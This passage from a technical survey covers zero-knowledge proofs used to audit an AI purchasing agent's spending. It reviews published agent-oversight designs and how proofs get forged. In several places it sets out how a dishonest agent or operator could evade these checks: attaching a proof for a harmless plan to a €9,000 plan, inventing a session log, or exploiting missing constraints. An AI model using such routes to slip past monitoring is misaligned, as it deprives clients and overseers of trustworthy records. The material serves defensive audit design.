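Lattices, a kind of geometric grid, offer a third foundation. Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions*, use them for a shared bank ledger with the same table layout as zkLedger. Averaged over 1,024 assets, a transaction takes 4.27 milliseconds to prove, 0.37 milliseconds to check and 1.87 KB to store per asset. However, on 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems. Matishak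 and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies raised a separate concern. In a joint statement published by the NSA, they wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring standards that are vulnerable to quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST did not name an affected algorithm either, leaving outsiders to guess.

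Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the same day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not say which algorithms the discovery affects or whether it involves quantum computers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The centre kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to quantum-resistant cryptography.

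On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation warned more specifically that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money (Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). It said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Operators should check whether this warning covers a proof system before choosing it.

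Breaking the curve would let someone forge proofs but would not necessarily reveal the log. Groth16 proofs and Bulletproofs reveal nothing private, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Pedersen commitments hide amounts just as well, but they would no longer bind the operator. In C = vG + rH, an operator that learned the number h for which H = hG could open a commitment to €9,000 as €900 by replacing r with r + (9,000 − 900)/h. A salted SHA-256 hash doesn't have this weakness, so it is the better commitment for a log that may matter in ten years.

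The date of a proof also matters. Suppose the operator proves in April that March's log obeyed the rules, and in 2032 someone finds a way to forge such proofs. A proof that first appears in 2032 is worthless. One that the client checked in April, or whose hash the operator published in April along with the log's roots, is still good evidence, provided that nobody could forge it at the time. That can be hard to know, because companies and governments may learn of a weakness long before the public does, as the December announcements show.

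The operator can protect itself by keeping the log and the salts, which let it prove the same statement again with a newer proof system as long as the SHA-256 roots remain reliable. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends planning for such replacements. For the purchasing agent, the contract could specify who may demand a new proof and for how many years the operator must be able to provide one.

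### Matching the system to the log

For a single limit checked before each payment, Bulletproofs are the natural choice among established systems. They need no setup and take milliseconds, and the proof is needed mainly until the payment goes out. If the operator might want to use these proofs as evidence later, it should also commit to the payments with salted hashes.

For the monthly log, a hash-based zkVM that hides its data is a sensible starting point. It needs no setup, a programmer can change the rules easily, and the proof doesn't depend on elliptic curves. An hour of computing and a proof of several megabytes matter little when the client receives one proof a month. Groth16 or PLONK with Poseidon makes more sense if the proof has to go on a blockchain, or if the operator serves thousands of clients with the same stable rules.

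For a continuous log, the operator should start with daily batches and add recursion only when the verifier has too many proofs to check. Hash-based recursion keeps the quantum resistance of the daily proofs but produces a larger final proof.

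## Designs published for AI agents

The operator of the purchasing agent could build its proof system from the standard parts described so far or start from a design published for AI agents. Most of these designs prove that a single action obeys a rule before the agent carries it out. They differ in what they hide and from whom, whether anyone has run the cryptography, and what connects the proof to the payment.

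### Aegis and its simulated proofs

According to Gopalakrishna, *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) was the first paper to propose proving policy compliance over an agent's private data. Its design combines digital identities for agents, encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and policy proofs made with Halo2, a PLONK-type system that needs no trusted setup. The paper reports a median proving time of 2.79 seconds and no successful attack in 20,000 attempts, both from a simulation of up to 1,000 agents.

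Adapala and Alugubelly did not time any proofs. Their simulation drew each proving time from a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve), with parameters they chose to match published benchmarks. The median of such a distribution is e to the power μ, so their μ of 1.025 gives 2.79 seconds. The reported standard deviation of 0.41 seconds also follows from the other parameter, 0.145, so the simulation's timing results only reproduce its inputs.

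The paper also tests whether its results are stable by raising and lowering the latency by 20%. If every proof took 20% longer, the median would rise to 3.34 seconds, but the paper reports 2.88 seconds and doesn't explain the difference.

Half of the simulated attackers impersonated another agent, and the other half tried to break a policy. None changed tactics after a failure. More importantly, the simulation contained no Halo2 proofs, so it couldn't test whether an attacker could succeed by forging a proof or exploiting a badly written circuit. Adapala and Alugubelly describe the evaluation as early-stage and plan to use the real software later.

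A more basic problem is that the sample circuit compares two public inputs, which the verifier could do without a proof. The inputs are an agent's clearance level and a document's classification level, both from 1 to 4, and the circuit checks that the clearance is at least as high as the classification. The agent's private state is listed as a hidden input but appears in none of the constraints. In the purchasing case, this would be like publishing a payment of €4,000 and the cap of €5,000, then attaching a proof that 4,000 is less than 5,000.

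The quantum resistance doesn't extend to the policy proofs either, because Halo2 relies on elliptic curves.

### A gateway that checks each request

Gopalakrishna built a working system and attacked it. In the case study with the $10 million cap, a check runs as follows:

1. The gateway looks up the rule in the signed registry and issues a one-time number. It adds the rule's version, the identities of both agents and the reference of the order.
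2. A prover next to the private data fetches the amount, commits to it and computes a proof. The proof's Fiat–Shamir challenge covers everything the gateway issued.
3. The gateway checks the proof, records the result and allows the order. It refuses any order that arrives without a valid proof.

One of the eleven adversarial experiments was an honest run, which passed. In the others, Gopalakrishna tried to get a proof for an order of $12.5 million, altered a valid proof, reused one under a different one-time number or a newer version of the rule, and tried to register rules without the governance team's signature. All of these attempts failed. The gateway also rejected an attack on the digit-by-digit range proof that committed to a "binary digit" of 2, which would let an amount exceed its permitted range.

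In another experiment, 2,000 random attempts to forge part of a proof all failed. This is weak evidence of security, because random guesses would almost certainly fail even against a flawed system that a clever attacker could exploit. Gopalakrishna calls the experiment a check of the implementation and otherwise relies on published security proofs.

The tests over live connections are more informative because many failures happen between components. Gopalakrishna sent orders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. The gateway refused an order with no proof, one with an altered proof, one above the cap, and one with a valid proof for a different order. All nineteen checks passed.

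The complete flow took about 1.5 seconds with the slow Python prover. For the fast Bulletproofs prover, Gopalakrishna adds up the times of the separate steps instead of timing the whole flow. The experiments test proofs that an amount is under a cap. Gopalakrishna leaves benchmarks of list membership, which the approved-supplier rule needs, to future work.

The gateway's audit record stores a Pedersen commitment to each amount, so the operator could also use the record to prove that the month's approved payments stayed within a total limit.

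### Binding a proof to an agent and its request

A proof that "some request obeys some policy" is of little use if an agent can attach it to a different request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández therefore define authorisation as a relation with four conditions, all of which must hold:

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The prover knows the secret behind the agent's public identifier | Another agent could use the proof |
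| The hidden request matches a public hash | A proof for a €4,000 payment could authorise a €9,000 payment |
| The hidden context matches a public hash | A proof made under one set of circumstances could pass under another |
| The request, the context and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy | The proof would have nothing to do with the rule |

The public statement also includes the policy's version, a one-time number and a time. The context can include anything about the situation that affects the decision, such as how much of the month's budget the purchasing agent has left.

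Their prototype implements only part of this design. It omits the context and builds the policy into the circuit without a public version number. It proves to a gateway that an agent's whole plan satisfies the policy, without revealing the plan or the agent's private attributes. In 20 runs on a desktop processor, making a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309. Both times include starting the software from the command line, which probably accounts for most of the checking time, since Groth16 proofs otherwise take only about 8 milliseconds to check.

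The size of the circuit casts doubt on how it binds the plan. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list SHA256(plan) = h_plan among the prototype's constraints, but they report only 531 constraints in total, and a single SHA-256 hash usually takes 25,000. The circuit's other hash, Poseidon, fits easily within 531, but the circuit almost certainly doesn't compute SHA-256. Ordinary software probably computes that hash and passes the result to the circuit.

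If so, a dishonest agent could prove that a harmless €4,000 plan satisfies the policy but supply the hash of a €9,000 plan. The payment software would compare the €9,000 plan with the public hash, find that they match, and pay. Groth16 wouldn't prevent this, because it protects the hash from changes only after the proof is made, and here the prover chose the wrong hash at the start.

The prototype would be safe from this attack if the circuit connected the plan to the hash in some other way. The simplest repair is to hash the plan with Poseidon inside the circuit, which would add a few hundred constraints for a short plan. Keeping SHA-256 would add at least 25,000 constraints and probably raise proving time to several seconds, which may be acceptable for one proof per plan but would be inconvenient before every payment.

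### Contracts that pay only with a proof

On a blockchain, the program that checks the proof can also make the payment. Two draft Ethereum standards use this to ensure that the executed request is the approved one.

Under *ERC-8366*, the client would put money into a contract (a program on the blockchain) and register a policy for each payment. The agent then finds a seller and submits a proof that the payment satisfies the policy. The contract reads the payee and amount from the payment itself and checks the proof against them. The proof goes in the field that normally holds a signature, so some existing digital currencies, including recent versions of the dollar token USDC, can use the scheme without changes.

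Each policy authorises one payment, so the purchasing agent's client would have to register 1,000 policies for March. The draft leaves budgets that span several payments to a later standard. The client could enforce the monthly total without any proof by putting only €400,000 into the contract, because the agent cannot spend more than the contract holds.

Fatonie and colleagues designed *ERC-8354* for any kind of action. A third party, such as a compliance department, checks the proposed action against secret rules and proves that the result was "allow". The contract recomputes the hash of the action it is about to carry out and refuses if the proof is for a different action. The proof also names the only address that may use it, since otherwise anyone watching the network could copy it from a pending transaction and use it first. A refusal includes a code showing whether a rule forbade the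 action, no rule permitted it, or the system couldn't evaluate the rules.

Like *ERC-8354*, *ERC-8366* leaves payments public, so anyone could see whom the purchasing agent paid and how much. Its developers note that hiding these details would require an underlying private payment system.

The drafts also differ in how thoroughly their developers have tested them. The reference version of *ERC-8366* passes 33 tests with a real Groth16 proof. For *ERC-8354*, the contract tests use a stand-in verifier, and the test of a successful action submits the word "proof" instead of a real proof. Fatonie and colleagues tested a real circuit separately. The checks they list cover the action, the single use of each proof and the permitted address, but not whether the secret rules are the registered ones. If the circuit lacks that check, a prover could substitute more lenient rules.

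In July 2026, the same developers listed other unsolved problems in *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*. An agent cannot act while the service that evaluates the rules is unreachable, and nobody outside the project had reviewed the design. *ERC-8354* was officially a draft in late August. *ERC-8366* was still a pull request in early August, a text submitted for inclusion in the official collection.

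Another proposal, *ERC-8150*, checks that a batch of payments matches what the user signed. According to *ERC-8366*, this design requires a new signature for each batch and keeps none of the terms private. It would suit a client who wants to approve each batch, but the agent would lose much of its independence.

### Counting messages with zk-MCP

The designs so far deal with actions that an agent is about to take. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, prove something about a finished session. In their system, zk-MCP, two agents exchange ordinary MCP messages that both can read. Afterwards, an agent sends an independent auditor a proof about the messages without sending the messages themselves. The circuit handles messages of up to 64 bytes in four steps:

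1. It checks that each message has the form {"type": "X"} and that any unused bytes are zero.
2. It extracts the type and compares it with eight known types. Each comparison gives 0 or 1, and the eight results must add up to 1, so every message has exactly one type.
3. It adds the results to eight running counts.
4. It computes a Poseidon hash of each message and its length.

The auditor sees the eight counts and one hash per message. For the purchasing agent, such a proof could show that a session contained 30 payment requests and 30 replies, but not the size of any payment. Jing and Qi also promise proofs of how many tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) an agent used and of whether its output was authentic, but the circuit they describe contains no constraints for either.

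The published hashes have no salt, which undermines the system's privacy. If a message contains only its type, as the required form suggests, only eight messages are possible, so the auditor can hash all eight and learn the type of every message in order. The system is supposed to reveal only the counts. Even if a version of the circuit allowed more content, short messages would be as easy to guess as the purchasing agent's payments would be without a salt.

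This contradicts Jing and Qi's privacy theorem. In their definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives a proof about one of them, and must not be able to tell which one. But the attacker can hash the first message and check whether the proof verifies with that hash. If it does, the proof is about the first message, and otherwise it is about the second. Jing and Qi argue that the hash is one-way, meaning that nobody can calculate a message from its hash, but this doesn't stop anyone from testing a guess. Adding a secret random salt to each message before hashing would solve the problem with little overhead.

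The hashes don't show that the messages are real, because the agent being audited supplies both and the auditor checks only that they match. An agent could invent a session and still produce a valid proof of its counts. If the two agents aren't colluding, the auditor could detect this by asking the other agent for its own list of hashes and comparing them, but the protocol as described doesn't include this step.

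Jing and Qi report an overhead of less than 4.14%, but it is unclear what the figure measures. They describe it variously as the overhead of generating proofs, the total overhead, and the share of time spent on verification. Proof generation begins only after the session ends, so it wouldn't delay any messages, however long it took. The percentage also depends on how long the session lasts, so the same proof would add a smaller percentage with a slower agent.

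They ran the software with circuits for 1 to 512 messages, and the proving time grew faster than the number of messages. They then chose eight messages per proof for the tests with three language models. At that size, the purchasing agent's 1,000 payment requests would need 125 proofs.

### Private logs and promises about them

The design closest to the purchasing case is a small open-source demonstration, dvelton's *AgentProof*. Its circuit takes an agent's session log and policy as private inputs and publicly outputs a commitment to the policy, the root of the log and the result. The policy can restrict which tools the agent uses, what data it accesses and the order of its actions. Visitors to the project's website can edit a policy, build a session and generate a real Groth16 proof in the browser.

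The circuit outputs the result, so a valid proof can also show that the agent broke the policy. A verifier must therefore check the result as well as the proof. It must also compare the policy commitment with the one agreed beforehand.

dvelton warns that the trusted setup is only for testing and isn't secure for production, so a proof from the demonstration has no value as evidence against a dishonest operator. dvelton also states that the proof doesn't show that the agent ran the policy at all. The project's list of proved properties includes an unmodified session log, but this holds only from the moment someone fixes the root. To use the design for March, the operator would have to publish the roots on a schedule, replace the setup, and add the sums and range checks for the spending limits.

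*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that already includes rules about totals and has a trusted verifier read the log. The company that provides an agent registers promises about the agent's behaviour and deposits money in a blockchain contract. Like the three purchasing rules, these promises can limit the agent to approved merchants, cap each payment and cap the total amount. If the agent breaks a promise, the contract pays the user a fixed sum.

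After every recorded action, the recording software signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user as evidence. It also regularly posts such hashes to the blockchain. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim, and the provider then has three days to give the log to the verifier. If the provider doesn't, or if the log doesn't match the hashes, the user wins as if the verifier had found a violation. The design assumes that the provider installed the software properly and that the software records what really happened.

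Hua and colleagues tested the rules on three collections of agent tasks. The system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the violations it missed depended on information that appeared only in ordinary conversation, such as whether the user had given permission. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record such information as structured data, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

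In the runs where the system found nothing, the log satisfied the formal rules even though the agent had violated its policy. A provider could have produced a valid zero-knowledge proof of the same rules for each of those runs. Purchasing limits are easier to express as formal rules because payees and amounts are already structured data, but a rule such as "only buy what the manager asked for" would have the same problem.

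Hua and colleagues mention that cryptographic proofs could replace the trusted verifier, which would even let the provider check its own log. Combining signed hashes during the month, rules over the whole log and a proof that keeps the log private would come close to what the purchasing agent's client needs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, also leaves proofs over logs to future work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that research still has to establish what can be proved about private audit trails, what resources that would take, and whether the proofs would be fast enough for audits. That paper deals mainly with chains of several agents, where permissions pass from one to the next and often can't be expressed as numbers.

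### Proofs about models and their outputs

Some designs prove that a computation about the agent ran correctly. In NiyamAI, which Katkar and colleagues published in August 2026, a separate AI model judges each tool call, and the call goes ahead only with a proof that this model ran correctly. According to Gopalakrishna, the proof hides the judging model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but leaves the data in the call visible. This design could help with rules that can't be written as arithmetic, such as "sensible purchases only". A client would know that the agreed model had approved the purchase, but the model could still be wrong. The judging model also has to be small, because proving a run of a large one is slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights.

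*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) avoids most of that computation by proving only a score calculated from the agent's outputs. A proof takes about 174 milliseconds for 1,000 outputs and 750 milliseconds for 4,000, compared with about two minutes for an earlier system that proves a model's entire computation. Only one designated auditor can check the proof, which prevents a compromised agent from looking for a more lenient auditor but also means a client couldn't use the proof to convince an insurer or a court. *VET Your Agent* defines a proof that a message is a genuine output of a particular agent without revealing the steps that led to it, but a genuine output can still break a spending rule.

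Two further designs concern single decisions. Distributed Sentinel, by Wu and Gong (April 2026), tracks sensitive information as it passes between agents. Gopalakrishna reports that it has an optional extension for Groth16 proofs about private values. *Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026) describes an architecture in which a verifier learns whether a sealed authorisation allows an action without reading the authorisation's terms.

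### One action or a whole month

The designs suggest that most developers prove one action in advance. Twelve of them use zero-knowledge proofs to check what an agent does or is about to do. Ten deal with a single action, plan or batch: Aegis, the proof gateway, the prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the three Ethereum proposals, NiyamAI, Distributed Sentinel, Hasbini's architecture and *0xagentio*, a project from a programming competition. Only zk-MCP and *AgentProof* cover a finished session, and neither describes a limit on total spending. The twelve aren't a complete list, so the exact proportion means little.

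This preference is practical because a check on one payment needs only a small circuit and doesn't depend on a complete log. An operator could also combine the two approaches. In *0xagentio*, each proof covers the policy, the action, the agent and a cumulative state, so that an old proof can't authorise a new request. If that state contained a commitment to the month's spending so far, each proof could show that the next payment keeps the total within €400,000. The last proof in March would cover the whole month if every payment needed a proof and each proof continued from the previous one.

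The designs are at different stages of development. Gopalakrishna ran the gateway on a local cluster of the kind companies use for online services, and Hua and colleagues tested 16 claims on Base, a live network built on Ethereum. Such tests show that the software works outside a simulation, but not how it would perform when customers and attackers have real money at stake.

| Design | What it checks | What it hides, and from whom | Evidence | Link to real events |
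|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapala and Alugubelly (Aegis) | One action | The agent's private data, from the verifier | Simulation without real proofs | None |
| Gopalakrishna (proof gateway) | One amount | The amount, from the agent that checks it | Measured, but attestation only with a mock authority | A prover beside the source, or an attestation |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | One plan | The plan and the agent's attributes, from the gateway | Measured prototype | None when the plan runs |
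| Fatonie and colleagues (*ERC-8354*) | One action | The rules, from everyone except whoever sets or audits them | Contract tested with a stand-in verifier, circuit tested separately | The contract carries out the action it checked |
| *ERC-8366* | One payment | Terms such as the price cap, from the public | 33 tests with a real proof | The contract releases the money |
| NiyamAI | One tool call | The judging model's weights | Measured | The tool call waits for the proof |
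| Distributed Sentinel | One value passed between agents | The value, from the agent that requests the check | Measured | None |
| Jing and Qi (zk-MCP) | Message counts in a session | The messages, from the auditor, unless they are easy to guess | Measured | None, because the agent supplies the messages |
| dvelton (*AgentProof*) | A session log | The log and the policy, from the verifier | Working demonstration with a test setup | Only the log's root |
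| Hua and colleagues | A session log, including totals | Nothing from the trusted verifier | Measured on three sets of tasks and tested on a live network | Recording software that the provider installs |

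## Checking a proof, and how false or leaky proofs arise

Whichever design the purchasing agent's operator chooses, the client receives a proof file and runs a program that returns "valid" or "invalid". "Valid" means that the file fits one specific verification key and one specific set of public inputs. Most of the client's work is therefore making sure, before running the program, that the key and inputs are the right ones.

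### A checklist for the client

Suppose the operator sends its proof for March in early April. The client should take these steps in order:

1. Obtain the circuit's source code, compile it with the agreed version of the compiler, and rebuild the verification key. A client that simply accepts the operator's key may be checking proofs for a circuit that lacks the supplier rule.
2. Compare the rule version with the contract. Otherwise, a proof could pass under an older version that allowed payments of up to €10,000.
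3. Compare the Merkle root with the one the operator published for March. Without this step, the proof could be about 1,000 invented payments.
4. Check the period and the number of entries. If the circuit accepts a range of entries, a proof about entries 1 to 970 has the correct root but ignores the last 30 payments.
5. Check that the proof includes the random number the client sent with its request. Otherwise, the operator could send an old proof again.
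6. Inspect every other public input, including the limits, the supplier root and any result that the circuit outputs. If nobody checks the supplier root, the operator can use a list that contains every payee.
7. Run the verification on the client's own computer with up-to-date software. A "verified" notice on the operator's website is no substitute, because the operator can display it for any file.

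The first step depends on the proof system. With a zkVM, the client compiles the agreed program and compares the result's fingerprint with the one the verifier uses. A Groth16 key also depends on random numbers from the setup, so the client can't recompute it from the source alone. The client needs the setup's public record to check that the key belongs to the compiled circuit and includes every participant's contribution.

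Software developers often get the sixth step wrong. *SoK*, the 2024 survey by Chaliasos and five colleagues, includes 13 flaws in the software around a circuit, and in nine the software passed on data without checking it. zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers*, an audit of software for hiding payment amounts on the Solana blockchain, describes a similar problem. Three components shared verification, so a developer who used only one got a verifier that left some public inputs unchecked. The auditors recommended that the verifier compute the expected values itself.

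Wraparound can also let a reused one-time number go unnoticed. The numbers n and n + p are identical in the circuit but different to software that looks for repeats, so the client should reject any input that isn't below p.

### Using a proof twice

Replay, the reuse of a valid proof, does the most damage when proofs authorise payments. After proving that a €4,000 payment obeys the rules, an agent could reuse the proof for a second €4,000 payment to the same supplier. Gopalakrishna's gateway prevents this by issuing a new one-time number for each request. Normally, this also stops the prover from preparing proofs in advance.

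The gateway should keep a list of used numbers rather than used proofs. In some proof systems, anyone who sees a valid proof can turn it into a different valid proof of the same statement, and the new proof wouldn't be on a list of used proofs. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum, keeps a list of used numbers. *SoK* explains that without this list, one user could withdraw repeatedly until the service was empty.

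Replaying a month-end proof is less harmful, because the root fixes March's log and what an old proof showed about that log is still true. But a fresh proof also shows that the operator still has the log. If an insurer asks for a proof in 2028 and receives only the one from April 2026, the operator may have deleted the log since then.

### Missing equations

A client can follow the whole checklist and still accept a false statement if the circuit itself is wrong. *SoK* analysed 141 flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2024 in systems that use zk-SNARKs, and 124 of them allowed false statements to pass. Of the 141 flaws, 99 were in circuits, and in 95 of those the circuit had too few constraints. Serious flaws specific to zk-SNARKs were common even in audited projects, appearing in 75 of the 107 audit reports surveyed.

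Suppose the operator's software adds up the 1,000 amounts and writes the total into the witness, but the programmer forgets to include the equation in the circuit that requires the total to equal their sum. Unmodified software writes the correct total, so ordinary tests pass. An operator whose agent spent €460,000 can change the software to write €390,000 instead. The circuit only compares that number with the limit, so it accepts the false total.

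Fourteen of the 95 flaws had this cause. In another 25, a circuit didn't check its inputs, sometimes because its programmer expected other software to do so. In 32, the programmer translated the intended logic incorrectly.

A programmer can also mislabel an input as public or private. If the supplier root is private when it should be public, the operator can choose its own supplier list, and the client never sees which list the proof used.

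After a programmer corrects any of these mistakes, the client must stop accepting the old verification key, or the operator could keep using the faulty circuit.

### Hashes that leave something out

A Fiat–Shamir hash must cover everything the prover could otherwise adjust after learning the challenge. If the hash in the small Schnorr example covered the public value y but not a, a forger could compute the challenge before choosing a, then work backwards to a value of a that passes the check without knowing the secret.

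Leaving part of the statement out of the challenge computation is similarly dangerous, because the forger can change that part after learning the challenge. The forger usually has to accept whatever random-looking value satisfies the equations. That wouldn't help an operator who needs the cap to be exactly 500,000 cents, but it could work for a commitment, which looks random anyway.

Solana's developers dealt with two such omissions within two months. In April 2025 a researcher reported that the program that checks proofs for confidential transfers left some components out of the hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn tokens from any account. Engineers found a similar problem elsewhere in the code the next day, and most of the network had installed both patches by the evening of 18 April. Auditors had examined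 the program before the report, and three security firms reviewed the patches.

On 10 June, a researcher from the audit firm zkSecurity reported another missing component. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the omission let a prover forge a proof that at least one of two statements is true, and so bypass the checks on transfer fees. Gopalakrishna's simpler range proof uses the same kind of proof to show that each binary digit is 0 or 1, so a similar mistake there would let an operator hide an amount above the cap.

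This time the engineers turned off confidential transfers the next day and disabled the whole proof program on 19 June. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) reports no known exploit of the June flaw and says hardly anyone was using the feature yet.

Incomplete descriptions can spread this mistake to many programs. *SoK* traces "Frozen Heart", a family of Fiat–Shamir flaws, partly to research papers that didn't specify exactly what to hash. The security firm OtterSec found that six independently written zkVMs, including Jolt and Nexus, left claims out of the hash. According to Rekt's *Default Settings*, OtterSec reported the flaws to the developers over several months and published its findings in March 2026.

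In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov presented an attack that works even if the hash omits nothing. They showed how to design a program that itself computes the hash function used to produce the challenges, which lets a dishonest prover get a false result accepted. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Schneier calls the situation highly contrived and doesn't expect the attack to break real systems, but notes that it rules out a general security proof for Fiat-Shamir.

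To use this attack, the purchasing agent's operator would have to choose the program. The client can make the attack difficult by insisting on a short program that it can read. The program needs hashes to rebuild the log's tree, so the client can't forbid hashing, but it can ask what each hash is for.

### Faulty setups and a weakened curve

The 2024 survey found no public reports of criminals exploiting a zk-SNARK flaw. In February 2026, an attacker exploited such a flaw to drain about $5,000 from Veil, a service for private payments. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* calls this the first known malicious exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol.

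Veil used Groth16, whose setup has two phases. The second phase makes two values in the verification key, γ and δ, different. These values keep the public inputs separate from the part of the proof that the prover supplies. Veil's developers skipped the second phase, so γ and δ were equal, and anyone could make the public inputs cancel out. The verifier then accepted proofs of any statement, true or false.

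Days later, researchers found the same mistake in Foom, a much larger lottery application. zkSecurity says some websites wrongly reported this case as an attack. Rekt disagrees, arguing that the blockchain records contradict the project's account of a friendly rescue. Nobody disputes the cause. A client can detect this error by checking whether the two values in the key are equal.

Reusing an old setup can also let a violation through. If the parties add a 24-hour spending limit to the circuit but keep the old Groth16 key, the verifier still checks proofs against the old circuit and accepts one for a month in which the agent broke the new limit.

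A correct setup doesn't protect a proof system if the mathematics beneath it becomes insecure. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation warned about BN254, an elliptic curve that many proof systems use. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, the foundation's researchers said that the curve "should now be treated as insecure" against today's attackers, but disclosed neither the weakness nor the cost of an attack. Justin Drake, one of the researchers, saw a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash with a single forged proof.

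Circom uses the BN254 prime by default, so this warning applies to Groth16 proofs from any Circom circuit that keeps that default. It also applies to a STARK inside a BN254 proof. The purchasing agent's operator should choose a different system for new proofs, and the client should ask for replacements for any old ones it still relies on.

Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time of the warning, and its developers can't repair it because nobody can change its contracts. An operator that uses a blockchain contract to check its proofs should therefore include a secure way to replace the verifier.

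### Flaws in libraries and verifiers

With a zkVM, the zkVM's developers write the equations instead of the operator's programmer. If they forget one, the mistake may affect every program that runs on the zkVM. Libraries for a zkVM can also have flaws. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes a critical one in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library accepted a value from the prover without properly checking that it belonged to the right set of numbers, so a dishonest prover could fake any pairing equality, a relation between elliptic-curve points that some signatures and proofs rely on.

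The zkVM's own proof system was sound, and programs that didn't use the library were safe. The purchasing agent's sums and comparisons wouldn't need the library. But if the program also checked a bank's signature with it, the operator could have passed off an invented statement as the bank's. OpenVM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0.

The flaw can also be in the client's software. In October 2026 the developers of another zkVM, SP1, fixed a verifier that could accept invalid proofs. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that a proof could declare dimensions that didn't match the data it contained. The flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 when they checked certain kinds of proof directly.

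What the client should do after a repair depends on where the flaw was:

| Flaw | How a proof made before the repair behaves | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| A missing constraint | It passes with the old key and fails with the new one, whether honest or forged | A new proof |
| An incomplete Fiat–Shamir hash | It fails in the repaired verifier, whether honest or forged | A new proof |
| A faulty setup | It passes with the old key and fails with the new one, whether honest or forged | A new setup and a new proof |
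| A missing check in the verifier | An honest proof should still pass, and a forged one should now fail | To run the repaired verifier on the old proof |
| An insecure curve | It still passes, whether honest or forged | A new proof from a different system |

The client should keep the version numbers of all the software with each proof, because otherwise it may not know which of its proofs a newly discovered flaw affects.

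### What would expose a forged proof

A forged proof looks like a valid one. With Groth16, someone who kept the setup's secret could forge proofs with exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so examining the file could not reveal the forgery. *SoK* notes that attacks can be especially hard to detect when a system hides its data. "No known exploit" is therefore weaker evidence for private systems than for public ones.

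The client has to look for the flaw or the false statement instead. The obvious first step is an independent review of the circuit by someone the operator didn't choose. The reviewer should examine the compiled constraints as well as the source, because a compiler can remove a necessary constraint when it shrinks the circuit. Solana's experience suggests that one review isn't enough.

Ordinary testing easily reveals when a program crashes or rejects a correct log, but it is a poor way to find missing constraints because the dangerous inputs are false witnesses that honest software never produces. The survey suggested deliberately generating slightly wrong witnesses and checking whether the circuit accepts them. *zkFuzz*, the 2025 tool that exposed the problem with LessThan, takes a similar approach.

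A second proof system protects against undiscovered flaws in the first. The client could ask for one proof from a zkVM and another from a hand-written circuit, both about the same root, and accept the month only if both are valid. A dishonest operator would then need a flaw in each. This works best if different people write the two versions, since one programmer could misread the contract the same way twice. Requiring two proofs also roughly doubles the chance that a technical fault delays an honest operator. Some blockchain projects already experiment with such combinations, sometimes using an enclave as the second system.

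The operator should keep the log and its salts so that it can replace outdated proofs. They can also expose a forgery. If the log behind March's root shows spending over the limit, the operator can't make a valid proof with corrected software. If the operator forged the original proof without a witness, there may be no log behind the root, and the client could discover this by asking the operator to open a few random entries. Neither test is possible without the log, so the contract should treat a missing log as a breach.

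### Machine-checked circuits and AI auditors

Formal verification means proving with a computer that a circuit has a certain property for every possible input, not only the tested ones. Its value depends on the property. Picus, one of the tools in the 2024 survey, checks a Circom circuit for missing constraints that would let the same inputs lead to two different outputs. This would catch the forgotten equation for the monthly total, but it wouldn't catch a supplier rule that was left out altogether, because the circuit would still give one definite answer.

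A stronger result is that every witness the circuit accepts describes a log that obeys the rules. To establish this, someone must also write the rules in a formal language. Even then, the result covers only the circuit. *SoK* warns that a flaw in the compiler or the proof system could make the whole system insecure.

Security auditors seldom used these tools up to 2024. In the 75 reports with relevant flaws, the survey found only five cases in which auditors had used tools made for zk-SNARKs. Some tools worked with only one circuit language, and others were slow because they relied on general-purpose solvers, which handle arithmetic modulo a large prime badly.

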